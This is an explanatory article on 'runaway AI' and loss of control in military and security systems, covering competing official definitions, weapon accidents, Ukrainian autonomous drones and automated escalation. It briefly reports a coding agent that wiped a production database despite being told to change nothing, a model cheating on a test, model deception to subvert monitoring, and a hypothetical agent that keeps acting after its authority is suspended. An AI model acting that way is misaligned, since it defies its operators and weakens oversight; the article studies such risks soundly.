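# Runaway AI and the case for limiting AI in military and security roles

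## What "runaway AI" means and how the word is used

Runaway AI is an informal name for an artificial intelligence system that takes consequential actions beyond what its operators authorised and that they cannot stop or contain in time. A system can run away in this sense without awareness or intent, for example because of a sensor fault, a badly written instruction or an unexpected reaction to another machine. "Rogue AI" and "rampant AI" are looser terms for the same idea.

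Concern about runaway AI is most pressing in military and security work, where a system's actions can kill people or start a conflict. Some people argue that the danger of runaway behaviour is reason enough to keep AI out of certain roles, such as choosing whom to attack. Whether they are right depends largely on which systems and failures they mean, because people use "runaway" for several kinds of failure that have little in common.

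### Weapons, decision support and agents

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) surveyed the kinds of AI that armed forces use or may soon use, from weapons to logistics and office work, and argued that a criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another. They would avoid the word "AI" in policy debates as far as possible and name the particular system instead. Most arguments about runaway AI concern autonomous weapons, decision-support systems or AI agents.

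An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person still switches it on and sets its limits, such as an area and a period of time, but does not pick the individual target. Wood and colleagues distinguish weapons that work alone throughout an engagement from those with "last mile targeting", where the software takes over near the end, for instance because a drone has lost its link to the operator. They treat swarms, in which many munitions act together, as a further case.

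A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but formally leaves the decision to a person. Such systems have existed since the 1970s, when developers wrote their rules by hand as decision trees. Developers now train them on large amounts of data. Wood and colleagues describe one example, MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts, and trained models then detect and track objects such as vehicles. Palantir says that users can also ask it questions in plain English. Because a system like this does not fire weapons itself, the danger lies in how people treat its output, above all in automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

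An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a company's payment system or a program that runs code, to carry out a task over many steps on its own. Someone gives the agent a goal, and it may pass some of the steps to other agents. Its permissions determine what it may do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts, lists examples such as executing code, initiating financial transactions, opening accounts online and communicating with other systems. Permissions matter to the definition of runaway AI because they are the closest thing an agent has to a written record of what its operators authorised.

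People usually describe oversight of these systems in terms of a loop. Military writers often picture a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a scheme from the American colonel John Boyd. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so the software proposes a target and nothing happens until an operator consents. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when an air-defence battery runs in automatic mode with an officer ready to order it to hold fire.

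These labels describe an arrangement, which is a poor guide to how much control anyone has. An operator in the loop with a few seconds per target and no way to check it may influence events less than an officer on the loop with good information and an hour to intervene.

### Where the words come from

The worry is older than the terms now used for it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described it in a December 1959 lecture, published the next year as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that people can always correct a machine because they made it. Machines already performed a limited range of tasks much faster than people, so a person might understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished, too late for criticism to help. He compared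 this to a driver who reacts so slowly that the car hits the wall before he brakes.

Wiener also wrote that to prevent a disaster, a person needs both a way to change the machine's course and the information to know that action is needed. If a machine handles incoming data faster than anyone can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

Wiener also expected that learning machines might one day decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such machines had already begun to beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. They would have to learn nuclear war from war games, because gathering enough real experience of it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival to do it. Researchers now use the term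 "misalignment" for this kind of mismatch between what a system pursues in practice and what its developers or operators want. Wiener did not use the word "runaway", but much of the later debate concerns the two problems he raised together, machines too fast to correct and machines given the wrong purpose.

"Rampant" has a less scholarly background, and owes its AI sense largely to *Marathon*, a series of shooting games by the studio Bungie that began in 1994, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Marathon Trilogy*. The first game takes place on a colony ship with three AIs, which by turns help and oppose the player. In the game's fiction, a rampant AI has gone insane and beyond human control, after passing through melancholia, anger and jealousy. The best known of the three, Durandal, is sarcastic and partly insane, but ends up as the player's only reliable ally. The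 word therefore suggests a mind that breaks down and turns on its makers, and very few real failures look like that.

Soldiers use "runaway gun" for a machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner lets go of the trigger, and the defence analyst Paul Scharre has compared malfunctioning autonomous weapons to it. This plainer usage doesn't imply that the weapon has goals of its own.

"Rogue AI" falls somewhere between the two. The term appears in serious policy work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by M.J.D. Vermeer for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. But "rogue" still suggests disobedience, so people tend to assume a motive before anyone has looked at what happened.

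### Official definitions of loss of control

Regulators and expert bodies generally prefer the phrase "loss of control" to "rogue" or "runaway". It sounds more exact, but the leading definitions differ on what it covers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control narrowly, as scenarios in which "one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It treats the unwanted outputs of present-day systems as a separate problem of reliability. It also sets aside what it calls passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens.

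The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments for companies that build such models, has a much wider definition. It covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss does not have to be lasting, or even serious.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) show how much the two definitions differ in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Their example is a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The case arguably falls under the EU wording, because the user clearly failed to direct the system reliably, but it falls outside the Safety Report's, because regaining control was simple. Even an AI model that cheats to get a high score on a test might count under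 the EU code.

They were comparing the code with the previous edition of the Safety Report, from January 2025, which used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". They pointed out that this phrase left it unclear whether a scenario would count if recovery was extremely difficult and costly but still possible. Under the new wording, such a scenario counts. But the older phrase still appears in the summary of the 2026 edition and in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a document on what safety researchers should work on.

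California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, takes a third approach. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", according to the archive copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law's long list of definitions does not include "loss of control", but the law does specify the harm that must result. A model that its developer could not shut down for a week would not meet this description if it hurt nobody.

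Other parts of the law fill some of the gap. A model's deception of its developer to subvert monitoring can count as an incident even if no one is injured, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if the foreseeable result of a single incident is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over a billion dollars in property damage. The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which matters for applying the law to the American armed forces.

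Some of these differences come from the documents' purposes. The Safety Report describes a distant and severe scenario so that governments can think about it. The EU code tells companies what to assess in advance, where broad coverage makes sense. SB 53 has to tell a company when to file a report, and it is easier to establish that someone was injured than whether a system was under control. None of the three would help an officer in the middle of an operation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) similarly argues that the two regulatory texts lack an "operationally complete definition" that could guide consistent oversight.

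Stix and colleagues looked at other industries and found that "loss of control" already has several meanings in defence. It can refer to an adversary gaining control of a nuclear or autonomous weapon, to stolen information, or to mishaps in air combat. In aviation it usually means an aircraft departing from its intended flight path. An air force officer and an AI safety researcher could therefore use the phrase for different events without realising it.

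### An operational definition

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence systems published in Eurasia Review in October 2026, proposes a standard that comes closer to something a commander could apply. Under this standard, control has failed for an operation when the evidence shows that accountable people cannot block a consequential action that exceeds the system's authorised scope, halt it once it is under way, or even contain its effects in the time the mission allows.

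The definition requires that accountable people be able to stop the system, not just anyone. The word "consequential" excludes trivial slips. "Authorised scope" ties the judgement to what people permitted, which they can write down beforehand. The definition includes a time limit because, as Wiener pointed out, an order to stop is useless if it arrives after the shell has landed. The time available depends on the task, so no single figure fits every system.

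The standard doesn't require anyone to show that the machine meant to defy an order. This seems right for military use. Intent is hard to establish, and a definition built around hostile or disobedient machines would miss what Stix and colleagues call pure malfunctions. They distinguish these from misalignment and argue that malfunctions might still occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem entirely.

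The article in Eurasia Review also separates four degrees of failure that public debate often conflates. The first and mildest is a wrong recommendation, such as a planning tool suggesting a bad route to an officer who can ignore it. The second is an unauthorised action, such as the tool booking lorries without permission. The third is a failed intervention, in which somebody orders the tool to stop but it keeps making bookings until it is too late to cancel them. The fourth is a system that no one can bring back under control. The article places the agent incidents that government testers and companies disclosed in 2026 among the milder degrees.

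The article's main example is a hypothetical military logistics system with authority to redirect shipments. An operator discovers that some of its data is unreliable and suspends that authority. The main interface acknowledges the order, and the operator continues to see a confirmation that the suspension worked. But the system had earlier delegated part of the work to a software agent, which is still issuing changes through a separate service when the deadline for safe cancellation passes.

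The simplest explanation is that the suspension reached the main system but not the agent, so the machine need not have resisted. The instructions the agent sent after the suspension may look exactly like the earlier ones, but a person had withdrawn the authority for them. If the operator had noticed and cancelled the changes in time, this would have been an unauthorised action that people contained. Once the deadline passed, it became a failed intervention. It is still not the worst degree, because somebody can presumably find the separate service and turn it off.

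The official definitions lead to different answers for this case. Under the Safety Report, there is no loss of control, since recovery is neither impossible nor extremely costly. Under SB 53, there is none unless somebody dies or gets hurt, for example because a unit runs out of medical supplies. The EU code is harder to apply because it refers to losing control of "a model". People did lose the ability to shut something down, but the fault may lie in the connections between programs. Under the operational standard, control clearly failed for that operation, whatever the eventual damage.

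It also allows a third verdict besides "in control" and "not in control", which is "unverified", for cases where the records are missing or unreliable. The operator in the example was in this position without knowing it, because the only evidence came from an interface that was wrong. The author would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to keep the system running, and reduce the system's permissions until better evidence arrives.

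Other writers grade loss of control by how bad the outcome is. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to put a cost on, four of which end in human extinction. They derived three categories from these: "deviation", for events that cause less than roughly $1.4 billion in damage; "bounded" loss of control, for great harm that people can contain, but with difficulty; and "strict" loss of control, for permanent catastrophes such as extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from February 2026, uses a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 means that corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs at scale.

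Such scales help a government decide what to prepare for. They are less useful during an event, when nobody has yet counted the damage, and most versions of the logistics case would count as a mere deviation. The weakness of the operational standard is that somebody must have defined the authorised scope. This is fairly easy for a system that redirects shipments but much harder for an agent told to "secure this network", because the operator may discover that an action was out of bounds only when the agent takes it.

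### What runaway behaviour is not

Autonomous behaviour that people ordered is not runaway behaviour. If a commander activates a weapon that picks its own targets within a set area, and it attacks the kind of target it was built to attack, it is doing what the commander authorised. The order may still be reckless or illegal, and many objections to autonomous weapons are objections to giving such orders. The distinction is less clear when people hand over authority that they cannot take back. The Singapore Consensus notes that deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems could lead to loss of control. In such a case, the release would be authorised, but the system's later actions might not be.

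Misuse is different again, because the AI does what its user intends. If a criminal uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's network, the remedy is to stop the criminal. Hijacking is harder to classify. If an enemy takes over a drone, its owners have lost control of it, which is often what "loss of control" means in defence usage. But the drone is not "outside of anyone's control", as the Safety Report's definition requires, because the enemy controls it. It makes sense to count hijacking as misuse, since a person causes it and the main defence is ordinary security.

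A program that mistakes a tractor for a tank, or invents a fact in an intelligence summary, has made an error. Error differs from runaway behavior in that people can, at least in principle, catch it before anything happens. This distinction holds up well for decision-support systems but poorly for weapons, where the mistaken identification and the irreversible act may be a second apart. The error can then become an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack, before anyone can intervene.

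The remaining uses of "runaway AI" cover four kinds of failure, some of which fit the definition better than others. A weapon can malfunction and attack against its operators' intent. An AI agent can exceed its instructions to finish a task. Automated forces on opposing sides can escalate against each other faster than people can intervene, even if each system is following its orders. Finally, a human overseer can approve one action after another without being able to judge any of them, which leaves the person responsible with little real control even though every action is formally authorised.

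## Weapons that act against their operators' intent through malfunction

Even a weapon with no computer can act against its operators' intent. A worn part can keep it firing after they want it to stop, and a false reading or a misunderstood switch can set it off.

### The runaway gun

In an ordinary machine gun, a metal part called the sear stops the firing mechanism when the gunner releases the trigger. If the sear is too worn to catch, the gun keeps firing. Paul Scharre, a former infantryman, writes in *Army of None* that the gunner then keeps the barrel pointed somewhere safe while somebody breaks the ammunition belt. He also recalls a soldier at his base in Afghanistan who began taking a light machine gun apart without unloading it. The sear came out with the pistol grip, and the gun fired across the outpost until someone broke the belt, though nobody died.

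A runaway gun can do only limited harm because it doesn't aim itself and its ammunition runs out. An autonomous weapon with a targeting fault could do more, because it would keep aiming at the wrong targets. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the damage a failing system could do before a human operator could correct it. This is roughly the rate at which the weapon does harm multiplied by the time until somebody stops it, up to a limit set by its ammunition and range. The damage also depends on the surroundings, since the same fault is worse in a city than at sea.

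In 2012, the financial firm Knight Capital could not quickly stop a malfunction in its new trading software. The software failed to register that its orders had gone through, so it kept placing them, at more than a thousand trades a second. The developers had not built in a way to switch it off. Engineers needed 45 minutes to halt it, and in that time, according to *Army of None*, the firm lost $460 million, which was more than all its assets.

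Scharre applied the idea to weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dive into any enemy radar it detects. Suppose both have the same flaw and mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. A HARM would hit a friendly radar only if one happened to lie in its narrow field of view during those few minutes. A Harpy is much more likely to find one, and its crew may be unable to call it back, but it can destroy only one target. A reusable drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval to fire could attack one friendly radar after another until it ran out of missiles. If a person had to approve each shot, the damage would fall to roughly the HARM's level.

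This is why Scharre thinks autonomous weapons carry a different kind of risk, even if they fail less often than people. He also points out that armies usually field many copies of a weapon. A software flaw in one copy is probably present in all of them, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time.

### The South African gun accident of 2007

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 others at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun was a computerised, twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon, and some coverage treated the accident as a robot's rampage.

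Press accounts of the event conflict. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), which appeared the next day and drew on another newspaper, described a gun that swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty, while an artillery officer risked her life trying to stop it. Three days later the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a different version, reported in the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). In his version, eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, on the first day that these soldiers used live ammunition in an exercise. Technicians had just repaired one of the guns when it fired a burst lasting an eighth of a second.

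No gun of this kind could fire hundreds of shells in an eighth of a second, so the two versions can't both be right. Scharre's book repeats the story of the officer. The minister's version seems more likely, since he had a few days to gather information. If the burst lasted only an eighth of a second, the gun had done all its damage before anyone could react.

The cause is better established. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that a board of inquiry under a retired general, Johan Jooste, found a mechanical failure on gun 124, at the connection between a selector lever and the mechanism that turns the gun from side to side. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported that the board and a separate police investigation both ruled out a software fault and human negligence. The accident was therefore a mechanical failure, like the worn sear. It provides very little evidence about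 artificial intelligence, although it shows how quickly a powerful weapon can kill the people standing next to it.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Software played a much larger part in two accidents during the invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down allied aircraft. A Patriot battery tracks objects in the sky by radar, and its computers classify them and show the results to a crew.

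Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system also sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen instantly.

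The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributing causes:

- The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have, and were so broad that a descending jet could match them.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and no cockpit warning told the aircrew about it.
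- The battery had not loaded the codes for another, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The inquiry also criticised the rules of engagement, the planning of air routes and the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The American investigation emphasised the aircraft's IFF failure more. It found that the crew had followed their rules and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

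After the accident, the Army kept Patriot batteries on standby so that they would not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery detected what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile. The track was false, probably caused by electromagnetic interference, perhaps from nearby radars. The operator didn't know this and switched the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare for an attack. But the battery was in automatic firing mode, so "ready" meant it could engage any threat at once. It launched a missile, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot. Scharre, who reconstructed the sequence, says Army investigators still did not know why the missile hit that aircraft. One possibility is that the missile's seeker locked on to the Hornet because the jet happened to be in the area.

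The Tornado and Hornet incidents were both unintended engagements, but only the second comes close to fitting the definition of runaway AI. The Patriot crew authorised the shot at the Tornado, so the computer did not exceed its permissions. In the Hornet case, the operator meant to prepare the battery but ended up firing it, and nobody could recall the missile. The failure still stayed small because people could return the battery to standby before it fired at anything else.

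### The US Navy's drone boats in 2025

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off the coast of California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat struck the first on its starboard side, went over its deck and crashed back into the water. Two competing companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. David Jeans reported the collision for Reuters in August 2025, using videos of it and interviews with a dozen people familiar with the programme. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) noted that the moving boat appeared to continue on its course afterwards.

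A few weeks earlier, in a separate test, a support boat towing another vessel capsized after a sudden acceleration, and its captain went into the water. GMT8 Press' *The US unmanned naval vessel team capsized during training* (2025), a brief summary of the reporting, attributed both accidents to software failures and human error. One problem was a communication breakdown between the boats' onboard systems and their separate autonomy software.

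The video leaves little doubt that the boats collided. The causes are less certain, because they rest on the accounts of unnamed people rather than a published investigation. The explanation is a familiar one, though, since a boat maker's product and a software supplier's product can each work on their own and still fail where they connect. The first boat only stopped. That became dangerous because another fast boat was heading towards it and neither the software nor the people supervising the test prevented the collision.

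### Why systems fail even when their parts work

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory, a general explanation for accidents like these, after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents become inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee, and tight coupling means that a failure in one part spreads to others so quickly that people have little time to react. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

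Three Mile Island shows how this works. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Then a pressure valve opened as designed but failed to close, and its indicator light failed too. According to Scharre, all of this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and more than two hours to discover the open one. None of the faults was remarkable, and the operators made sensible decisions based on misleading instrument readings.

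A system can malfunction even when no part of it breaks. When F-22 fighter jets first flew across the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The crossing was foreseeable, but nobody had tested how the software would handle it.

The Hornet accident followed a similar pattern. A false radar track appeared, an operator responded reasonably, and the battery did what its settings allowed. The standby order may even have contributed. It prevented automatic firing while the battery was on standby, but it also meant that the danger came when an operator under pressure switched the battery back to ready.

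A rare failure becomes likely when it has enough chances to occur. If a system has a small probability p of making a fatal mistake in each encounter with a friendly aircraft, and encounters are independent, the probability of at least one mistake in n encounters is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of failure and two million encounters, this is about 86%. The situation in 2003 was similar. The US deployed 60 Patriot batteries, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two mistakes are very few for that many observations, but they amount to 18% of the 11 Patriot engagements, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable.

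Software adds many places for hidden faults. Scharre cites estimates that even rigorous testing leaves between 0.1 and 0.5 errors in every thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which at that rate would mean between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but testers cannot try every combination of conditions to find the ones that aren't. NASA did remove every error from the space shuttle's software, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and the work took teams of engineers enormous effort.

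Weapons also face enemies looking for weaknesses, which power stations mostly don't. An opponent can hack a system, feed it false data, or learn how it behaves and exploit its behavior. In another war, an enemy could deliberately cause the kind of interference that happened by accident in 2003.

An important weakness of normal accident theory is that it predicts accidents will happen over a long enough period, but not how long that period is. Commercial aircraft are also complex and tightly coupled, yet they very rarely crash. A commander who learns that a weapon will eventually fail still doesn't know whether to expect the failure next week or in fifty years. Scharre accepts that the rate is often impossible to predict, which is partly why he asks how much damage a failure would do and not only how likely it is.

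### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Some researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic. They study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, which run dangerous, complicated systems for years with few serious accidents. These organisations train constantly, look for small errors before they become large ones, and expect people to speak up when something seems wrong.

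The US Navy's Aegis, a ship-based combat system, can track and shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. It has a highly automatic mode for attacks too fast for people to handle one by one. Scharre's *Army of None* compares it to a dangerous dog on a tight leash. Its crews supervise it closely, and a hardware control lets them cut the power needed for a missile launch, whatever the software is doing.

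Scharre asked Captain Galluch, an officer with decades of experience with Aegis, what he would think of switching a ship to this automatic mode, enabling it to fire and sending the whole crew ashore. It was the only question in a four-hour interview that Galluch could not answer immediately. He then said the Navy might come to trust such a system through detailed simulations, live-fire exercises and gradual steps. But he expected its early use to lead to an accident like that of the *Vincennes*, the Aegis cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. He said that understanding Aegis had been "a thirty-year process".

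The Aegis record is good evidence that careful people can make a complex weapon much safer, and the Army also corrected the faults behind the Patriot accidents. But both services learned partly from disasters, and a weapon that kept learning in the field could change after its crews had come to understand it. Scharre doubts that the lessons would carry over to weapons without any supervision. High-reliability organisations depend on people who can notice a problem and step in, and a fully autonomous weapon would have nobody to do either. In wartime, an enemy would also be working against safe operation.

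### Drones without a link in Ukraine

By 2026, several reports from the war in Ukraine described drones that had attacked without any link to an operator. Most drones with AI in that war do something more limited. In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), a weapons expert describes a Ukrainian drone that lost its connection in November 2025 and then hit what was probably a Russian tank. An operator had already chosen the target, so the software only finished the attack.

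The best-documented case involving a more autonomous weapon occurred in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station. According to Ukrainian officials and drone experts interviewed for the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), its software was then supposed to find an exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone crashed into a wall on the way and exploded.

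Considerable physical evidence supports this account. Investigators found drones with cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. They said the computer was not encrypted, so they could read its code, including the types of target the drone had been trained to recognise. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two recovered drones were its own. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the evidence, adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals, but notes that the wreckage shown in the article came from other drones. The evidence that Russia is testing such weapons is therefore strong, but the claim about this particular drone depends more heavily on officials from Ukraine, which is a party to the war.

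Another Russian drone, the V2U, may be even more autonomous. Salon describes the gas station strike as a "less comprehensive form" of autonomous targeting, because people chose the place. The V2U's design allows it to search for and select targets itself, and examples recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment operators would need. This is firm evidence of what the drone can do but weaker evidence of what any V2U has done, since the missing equipment doesn't show how much freedom its operators gave it.

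The most extreme report is also the least supported. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, that his drones killed Russian soldiers without any human direction in a 2024 trial. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he said that the drones would kill everything they found in a given area, that they had no video feed, and that his company had not repeated the trial. The claim rests on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in the drones, and they sent back no footage that could confirm it.

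Expert assessments changed after the July strike. Before it, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). After the strike, Kateryna Bondar of the think tank told Kramer that the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

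If these reports are accurate, the autonomy was intended, and the lack of a link did not in itself put the drones out of control, since an artillery shell cannot be recalled either. Runaway behaviour also requires an action that the operators did not authorise. Local officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia. If they are right, the operators ordered attacks on gas stations, even if those attacks were unlawful. The crash into the wall is harder to classify. It was probably unplanned, and no one could have corrected the drone's course, but a drone with a human pilot might have hit the wall too.

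Without a communication link, operators cannot deal with a weapon's errors. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gave the example of a drone that has to fly 200 kilometres alone and develops a fault on the way, so that it threatens friendly troops or civilians. Its operators might not find out. This would be runaway behaviour, and the operators would have accepted the possibility when they launched the drone.

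Kokhanovskyy's description shows a problem with the definition. If an operator authorises a drone to kill everything in an area, the drone does not exceed its instructions by killing a medic or a soldier trying to surrender there. A broader order leaves fewer actions that would count as running away, even though it gives the operator less control over who dies. For such weapons, it is more useful to ask whether the operator could reasonably predict what the drone would find than whether the drone exceeded its orders.

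Each Molniya can explode only once, which limits the damage a single malfunction can do. But UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* cites Serhiy Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to Ukraine's president, as saying that Ukrainian forces now detect dozens of autonomous Molniyas every day around Zaporizhzhia. If these drones run the same recognition software, a mistake in it could send many of them to the same kind of wrong target before the Russian side noticed.

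## Automated forces that escalate against each other

Suppose one country programs its patrol drones to fly closer to any ship that switches on a targeting radar, and its rival programs its ships to switch on that radar whenever a drone comes closer. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they make each response trigger the next. If the rules also allow warning shots, the two countries could be exchanging fire before an officer on either side understands how it started, even though no system malfunctioned and nobody chose this result.

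Scharre and others call this a flash war, a rapid escalation caused by automated military systems that react to each other faster than people can step in. Commanders authorised each rule, but it still counts as runaway behaviour because they did not authorise the battle that the rules produced together and could not stop it in time. The risk is also hard to find in advance, because engineers could inspect either system without discovering a fault, and they can't test their own software against the rival's, which is secret.

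No flash war is known to have happened, so the evidence for the danger is indirect. The usual comparison is with the stock market.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already down more than 4% for the day. They suddenly fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official report, the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. (The SEC is the American stock-market regulator.)

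Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the agency that regulates futures markets, stressed in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. Then an investment firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the report quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

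High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and began trading them back and forth. In one 15-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading added almost no real demand, but it raised the volume, and the selling program was designed to sell faster as volume rose. The futures exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

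Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulators' explanation had failed to convince some people in the industry, even though the investigators had spent almost five months on it and could demand trading records from the firms involved. After a clash between two armies, each side would have only its own records, and its leaders might have to decide within minutes whether the other side had attacked on purpose.

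Regulators responded to the crash by making trading halts easier to trigger. A halt gives people time to find out what is happening. The old rules, as the SEC explained, required a 10% fall before the first market-wide halt, about as far as the market fell in total on 6 May. The new thresholds are 7%, 13% and 20%, according to IFLR's *PRIMER*. The first two normally stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third closes the market for the day. Other rules limit how far the price of a single share can move within five minutes.

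A Foreign Policy (2018) article on military AI says that "battlefields lack these fail-safes." An exchange can halt all trading at once because every order passes through its computers, and traders can be confident that nobody else is trading during the pause. No one has that control over two opposing armies. Hotlines let leaders talk but don't stop any weapons. A country that paused its own forces would have no way to verify that its enemy's software had stopped too, and might lose ships or aircraft while it waited.

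The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has suggested that armed forces build circuit breakers into their own AI systems, modelled on those in financial markets. A country could do this without its rival's agreement. It would offer weaker protection than a shared halt but could still matter a great deal, as a simple calculation shows.

### A simple model of escalation

Imagine two automated forces that take turns, with one move every second. Each measures the intensity of the other's last move and answers with k times as much. If the first move has intensity a₀, the intensity after n seconds is

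aₙ = a₀ × kⁿ

With k = 1.2, each response is 20% stronger than the move before it. The intensity doubles about every four seconds, reaching about 240 times its original level after half a minute and about 56,000 times after a minute. With k = 0.8, each response is 20% weaker, and after a minute the intensity is less than two millionths of its original level. With k = 1, the exchange continues indefinitely at the same intensity.

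A military planner might reasonably choose 1.2, since responding a little more strongly than the enemy could discourage further attacks. But if both sides reason this way, the exchange escalates. The value of k determines whether the exchange grows, but people can interrupt it only if there is enough time between moves. If the same two forces moved once a day, the 60 moves would take two months, and diplomats would have time to intervene.

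If one side answers each attack with one 1.2 times as intense and the other with one 0.8 times as intense, each pair of moves multiplies the intensity by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the exchange slowly dies out. One side can therefore prevent a spiral by itself if it is restrained enough. Against an opponent with a factor of 1.2, it would have to keep its own factor below about 0.83. But it wouldn't know the opponent's factor beforehand, and its commanders might not accept answering every attack with a weaker one.

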